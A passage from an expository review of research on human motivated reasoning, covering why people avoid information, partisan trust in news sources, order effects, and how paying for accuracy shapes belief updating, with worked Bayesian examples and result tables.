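If the investor couldn't trade, her behaviour would show which of the two motives she has. Suppose her money is in a pension that she can't touch for ten years, and the balance has no bearing on how much she should save elsewhere. She no longer has a reason to avoid looking if she was afraid of selling in a panic, but she will still avoid it if the figure itself upsets her. The table shows how this and two other changes would affect people with different reasons for refusing information.

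| Change in the situation | Distrusts her later self | Wants others to know she hasn't looked | Finds the belief painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a choice left to make | No reason to refuse | No reason to refuse | Still refuses |
| She privately commits to a choice before looking | No reason to refuse | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| She can look without anyone knowing | Still refuses | No reason to refuse | Still refuses |

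In the first row, someone with no reason to refuse the information has no practical reason to look at it either, so a failure to look wouldn't show much. Giving up money to stay ignorant would show more, but only if she had no decisions left that the information could affect. A person at risk of Huntington's disease who has retired and finished having children, for example, may still have a will to write or a daughter to advise.

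People who want a moral excuse are harder to classify. Someone might avoid learning what the stranger would get so that she can take the $6. Once she has taken it, she no longer needs an excuse, but she may still refuse to find out, because she would feel guilty if the stranger got only $1. She is then avoiding a painful belief, even though she first avoided the information in order to make a selfish choice.

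The kind of news people avoid also helps show why they avoid it. Maya fears hearing that vaping is safe, which would be pleasant to believe, so a dislike of painful beliefs can't explain her refusal. It could explain why the author avoids her editor, since hearing that she has little talent would both hurt and discourage her. One could test whether the hurt or the discouragement matters more by offering her the editor's opinion after she has finished the book and decided never to write another.

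## Experiments that separate accuracy, strategy and wishful belief

It is harder still to find out why someone who has read the evidence doesn't believe it. In the experiments on scrutiny, people who wanted an argument to be wrong usually also expected it to be wrong. Researchers have since tried to separate the wish from the expectation.

### The same reaction for different reasons

Suppose Nora and Owen were both undecided about rent control, and both are now 80 per cent sure that it does more harm than good. Nora read evidence that was four times as likely to appear if this is true as if it is false, so her move from 50 to 80 per cent follows Bayes' rule. Owen, who is a landlord, read evidence that justified a move to only 60 per cent, and the rest of his increase came from wishful thinking.

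Both then read a report in favour of rent control from the unknown institute described earlier, which they think has an even chance of being reliable. If both now follow Bayes' rule, their beliefs fall from 0.8 to 0.57. A researcher who first measured their beliefs at 0.8 could not tell which of them had been wishful.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, build on a formal account of this problem that Little published the same year. They think a motive that affects only a person's prior is nearly impossible to detect with any experiment, and that it does less harm in the long run because Nora and Owen will end up agreeing if they see enough evidence.

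A motive that distorts how people handle new evidence should be easier to detect, but only if the researcher knows how far the evidence should move them. Suppose Owen's belief falls only to 0.71 after he reads the report. He may be resisting the report, or he may have already thought the institute had only a one in four chance of being reliable, in which case his belief should be 0.71.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this kind of ambiguity undermines two standard experiments. In one, people read about a study whose methods are always the same but whose conclusion is either welcome or unwelcome to them. In the other, they read the same information endorsed by either their own party or the other one. Besides changing what people want to believe, a different conclusion also changes how well the study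 fits their prior beliefs, and a different party also changes how far they trust the source.

Lilley and Wheaton (2024) likewise point out that it may be rational to disregard information far from one's prior, because it seems less plausible. Little and Nunnari report that Lilley and Wheaton compared how people responded to information presented as fact and as a hypothetical. People changed their beliefs less when it was presented as fact, particularly when it was unfavourable. The hypothetical case is a useful benchmark, but people may accept a surprising figure for the sake of argument and still have good reason to doubt that it is true.

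In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola says most scholars now agree that the remedy is for the experimenter to change the motive itself, but argues that nobody had yet done this cleanly.

### A message that should change nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) designed messages that should not change anyone's trust in their source, instead of working out how much a message should change each person's beliefs.

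In one question, he told participants that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, just before Barack Obama became president. They then guessed the rate in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. They had to choose a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs.

The computer then told them that the answer was higher than their guess, or that it was lower. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and had to say how likely the message was to have come from True News.

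A Republican who guesses 60 believes the answer is equally likely to be above or below 60, so True News and Fake News each have a one-half chance of sending her the message "higher". She therefore can't infer anything about the source from the message. The same is true for a Democrat who guesses 45. Unlike the institute's report, neither message contradicts anyone's prior.

Thaler models a motivated person as someone who follows Bayes' rule with one extra term. In terms of odds,

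odds of True News = prior odds × (chance of the message from True News ÷ chance from Fake News) × motive.

The term in brackets is 1, so a Bayesian keeps her prior odds. So does someone whose only error is responding too little to evidence, because there is no evidence about the source. If the prior odds are even, and a person multiplies them by 1.2 for a welcome message and divides them by 1.2 for an unwelcome one, her trust will be about 0.545 in the welcome message and 0.455 in the unwelcome one.

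Thaler found an effect of roughly that size. In 2018 he recruited Americans online, and 987 of them passed his checks for attention and comprehension. They answered questions on nine political topics, including refugees, racial discrimination, climate change and gun laws. Those who preferred one party thought messages favouring it were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages favouring the other party. The difference was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among strong partisans. Thaler found it again when he repeated the experiment a year later.

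He also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. People's trust was about 4 points higher for welcome political messages than for neutral ones, and about 5 points lower for unwelcome ones. In Hagenbach and Saucet's experiment, by contrast, receivers doubted less when doubt was unpleasant but did not clearly doubt more when it was flattering.

On political topics, participants trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. Their errors tended to favour their own party, so a true message often went against what they wanted to believe.

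Besides rating messages, half of the participants could revise their guesses, and they were more likely to follow a message that favoured their party. This suggests that people weren't rating welcome messages highly just to show support for their party, since anyone doing that would already have shown it in their first guess and had no reason to move further. The revisions also tended to move guesses away from the average guess, so people polarised in response to messages from which they should have learned nothing.

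Another explanation, that the message made participants reconsider a hasty first guess, is harder to rule out. If second thoughts raised a participant's belief in her party's answer from 0.5 to 0.545, she should give a welcome message a 0.545 chance of being true and an unwelcome one 0.455, just as if her reasoning were motivated. Thaler replies that people spent almost the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). But the same second thoughts after either message would produce the same gap in trust, even if the times were equal. He also notes that the explanation overlaps with his own, since the message may remind people of what they want to believe. But people might instead remember more arguments for their own side.

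Even with that doubt, this is the best evidence so far that political loyalty affects whom people trust, because differences in the priors people reported can't explain the result. But it concerns only trust in a source, because Thaler's participants did not choose between sources and had no arguments to check for flaws.

He asked some of them how much they would pay for a message. They would pay something, even though the message should have been worthless to them, and they valued political messages no differently from neutral ones. So he found no sign that people avoid information on subjects where they are prone to distort it.

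### Good news is not enough

If people trust welcome messages because pleasant beliefs make them happy, they should also trust good news that has nothing to do with politics or themselves. Thaler tested this in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), using the same method with 1,521 people. The topics included infant mortality, other people's happiness and the percentage of children with a form of leukaemia who survive for at least five years.

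| What the message favoured | Extra trust in the message (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Good news about the world | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| The participant's political party | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| The participant's own performance | 8.5 | 2.7 |

Good news made no difference, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as those for politics and performance. In a separate survey, most respondents expected good news to make others happier. But about as many predicted that people would trust bad news too much as predicted that people would trust good news too much.

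This counts against the idea that people distort evidence whenever a belief would be pleasant. It is weaker evidence about someone at risk of Huntington's disease, who may care far more about her own future than about a national survival rate. Thaler's results also don't apply directly to refusing a test, because he studied how people respond to news they have already received.

He suggests that people distort beliefs that are useful to them, for instance to defend their self-image or persuade others. His results fit this explanation, but he didn't vary whether participants had anyone to persuade.

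### Learning the same facts in a different order

Little and Nunnari did vary this. Their test relies on the fact that the order of the evidence doesn't affect a Bayesian's final belief. Suppose a voter starts at even odds that a proposal is good. An endorsement from her party doubles those odds, and an argument for the proposal triples them. She ends up at odds of six to one, a probability of about 0.86, whichever she sees first.

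If an endorsement makes a reader want a proposal to be good, it can affect how she reads the argument for it only if she sees the endorsement first. Researchers can therefore compare people who receive the same information in different orders, without needing to know how strong the argument is.

In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real proposals from American state ballots. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show some participants a list of Democratic supporters and Republican opponents, and others the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposal, before or after seeing the list.

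People showed many of the familiar signs of bias. They rated arguments that agreed with their prior beliefs about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and endorsements from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a favourable argument did. But endorsements had no greater effect when they came first, so these signs could reflect a sincere belief that one's own party tends to support better policies.

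The second study left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. When people learned their side only after reading four pieces of information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7 points more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 points.

This resembles the results for students who learned their side of a lawsuit before reading the testimony. About half of the additional effect built up while people were still reading. They also remembered the information that helped their side slightly better, but this difference could be due to chance.

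The two studies used much the same materials, so the comparison suggests that having to argue distorts reading more than party loyalty does. Someone who must write an argument can reasonably focus on points she can use, but she, like the debaters, should allow for that selective focus when she forms her own opinion.

The results don't contradict Thaler's, because people didn't already associate the ballot proposals with a party. Thaler's topics were already partisan, and many of his participants had probably argued about them before. Little and Nunnari's method doesn't easily work on such topics, because it is hard to find abortion proposals with prominent supporters in both parties, and people would already have their motives whatever order they saw the evidence in.

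### One clue with two meanings

A simpler way to change what someone wants to be true is to pay them if a particular answer is true. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) reports that an earlier experiment by Barron did this with clues people knew how to interpret, and they updated roughly as Bayesians would. Qiao wondered whether wishes matter more when the same clue has two possible explanations.

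Participants had to judge whether a computer had drawn a ball from urn X or urn Y. Each of two carts held its own pair of urns, and the computer was equally likely to use either cart. A purple ball might be evidence for X in one cart and for Y in the other.

Suppose each urn contains ten balls, X and Y are equally likely, and the carts are as follows.

| | Purple balls in X | Purple balls in Y | Belief in X after a purple ball |
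|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Cart B | 3 | 8 | 0.27 |

A Bayesian considers both carts, weighting each by how well it explains the ball. Ten of the 21 purple balls are in X urns, so she should put the probability of X at 10 ÷ 21, or about 0.48. Other people might use only the cart that best explains the ball. That is cart B, which has 11 purple balls to cart A's 10, so they would put the probability of X at 0.27.

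Now suppose X pays more, and wanting it makes people give the purple balls in X urns 1.3 times their proper weight. They then treat cart A as having 12.1 purple balls and cart B as having 11.9, so A seems the better explanation.

| | No preference | Prefers X |
|---|---|---|
| Considers both carts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Picks the better explanation | 0.27 | 0.75 |

The same small bias barely moves someone who considers both explanations, but it can completely change the mind of someone who settles on one.

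Qiao first had participants report beliefs in rounds where both urns paid the same, and used these reports to classify how they reasoned. More than 60 per cent considered both carts, about 17 per cent picked one, and the rest hardly responded to the balls. When urn X paid more, belief in X rose by 1.7 percentage points overall, by 8.4 points among those who picked one cart and by 0.5 points among those who considered both.

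The theory also predicts that wishes matter most when the two explanations fit almost equally well. The results leaned that way but were not statistically significant. The classification of participants is also uncertain, since a different statistical assumption puts about a third of them in the group that picks one explanation. That group still responded more strongly to the payment.

This experiment comes close to what Merola asks for. The same people faced the same problems with and without a reason to prefer an answer, and nobody's self-image or politics was at stake. It shows that wanting an answer to be true can by itself distort beliefs, though only slightly on average. Participants had no audience to persuade and could not choose their evidence, so the experiment can't show how the effect of wishes compares with that of needing to persuade others, or whether wishes lead people to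 avoid information.

### Choosing evidence and using it

People who choose their own evidence may hold mistaken beliefs because they chose badly or because they misread what they chose. Researchers can separate these two causes by giving some people evidence they did not choose.

In Coffman and colleagues' experiment on judging candidates, half of the participants could choose how many of five clues to buy, and the other half had to look at all five. Those who had to look at them all misjudged 16 per cent of candidates, compared with 25 per cent for those who could choose.

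Each clue was right 75 per cent of the time, so someone who followed the majority of the five would have been wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Using the clues badly therefore accounts for roughly 6 percentage points of error, and choosing to see too few accounts for another 9.

In both problems, participants exaggerated the difference between men and women whenever one group had done better, and those who exaggerated most at the start were less likely to buy any clues. People who had to see every clue also interpreted them unevenly. When 60 per cent of men had passed, these participants remained more hopeful about a man after an unfavourable clue if only 40 per cent of women had passed than if 60 per cent had.

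Women benefited in the same way when women had done better, and on average participants favoured neither sex, which is evidence against prejudice as the explanation. Coffman and colleagues conclude that errors of thinking are enough to bias both how people search for information and how they use it. But they designed the experiment to study such errors and gave participants no reason to want a particular result, so it can't show that motives are unimportant elsewhere. They also mention experiments by Eyting in which people looked for information that suited their motives.

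Evidence that people choose may also persuade them more. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* describes an experiment on Covid-19 vaccines with 1,066 people in Taiwan in November 2021. Participants estimated how effective five vaccines were, ranked the vaccines by how much they wanted to read about each, and chose up to three. The researchers then randomly showed them reports either on vaccines they had chosen or on others. This let the researchers see how people respond to evidence they would normally have skipped.

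People mostly chose reports on vaccines they already thought were effective. This makes sense for someone deciding which vaccine to have, even though it looks like selective exposure, because a report on a vaccine she would never accept is unlikely to change her decision. How unsure people were about a vaccine affected their choices less, although a report can teach them more when they are unsure.

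People changed their beliefs substantially more after receiving a report they had chosen than after receiving one they hadn't, even after controlling for how far the report differed from their prior beliefs. The study's explanation is rational selection, meaning that people choose the information they expect to be persuasive.

That explains their choices better than it explains what happened afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, someone who has read two equally reliable reports shouldn't give one more weight because she asked for it. Someone who does may have read it more carefully, trusted it more from the start, or wanted good news about a vaccine she hoped to get. The researchers randomised which reports people saw, but not which ones they wanted, so the results can't separate these reasons.

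The result matters for experiments like Guess and Coppock's, which measure the effect of evidence on everyone who receives it, including people who would never have chosen to see it. The same evidence might have a larger effect on people who seek it out, but it would reach fewer people outside the laboratory.

### Paying for accuracy

If people search and scrutinise selectively because attention takes effort, a large enough prize for accuracy should make them examine both sides, as higher stakes would for Hanna. If they are protecting a belief, a prize should help only if it is worth more to them than the belief. A prize shouldn't help people who don't realise they are making a mistake.

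Small prizes for accuracy do not remove the bias. Thaler's participants could raise their chance of winning $10 by judging sources accurately, yet they still trusted their own party's messages more. The penalty for bias was tiny, however. Someone who said 0.6 when she should have said 0.5 would expect to lose one point out of 100, which reduced her chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point and her expected winnings by about one cent. Thaler also paid everyone on the same terms, so his results can't show whether the gap would have been larger without payment.

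The debating competitions provide a better test because the size of the prize varied. A bigger prize made no clear difference. But the debaters had already prepared their arguments when they answered, so a prize announced afterwards could make them report their beliefs more carefully but couldn't change which arguments they had looked for.

When people searched for information with money at stake, as when they chose between biased advisers or bought clues about candidates, they often searched badly. They had little reason to want a particular answer, so the most likely explanation is that they misjudged how useful the information was.

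If so, people who reason more carefully should do better. In *Bayesian or biased?*, people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up with political beliefs closer to an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. The study found little evidence that they used this ability to defend their party's position. But it compared people who already differed in how they think, so it doesn't show that a prize would make anyone think more carefully.

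There is less evidence on scrutiny. Taber and Lodge's students spent longer on opposing arguments, while Thaler's participants, who could earn money for accuracy, spent no longer on unwelcome messages than on welcome ones. This difference can't be attributed to the money, because each of Thaler's messages was a single sentence with no reasoning to examine. To measure the effect of paying for accuracy, researchers would have to let people choose among real arguments on both sides, tell them about prizes of different sizes before they start, and record what they open and how long they spend on it.
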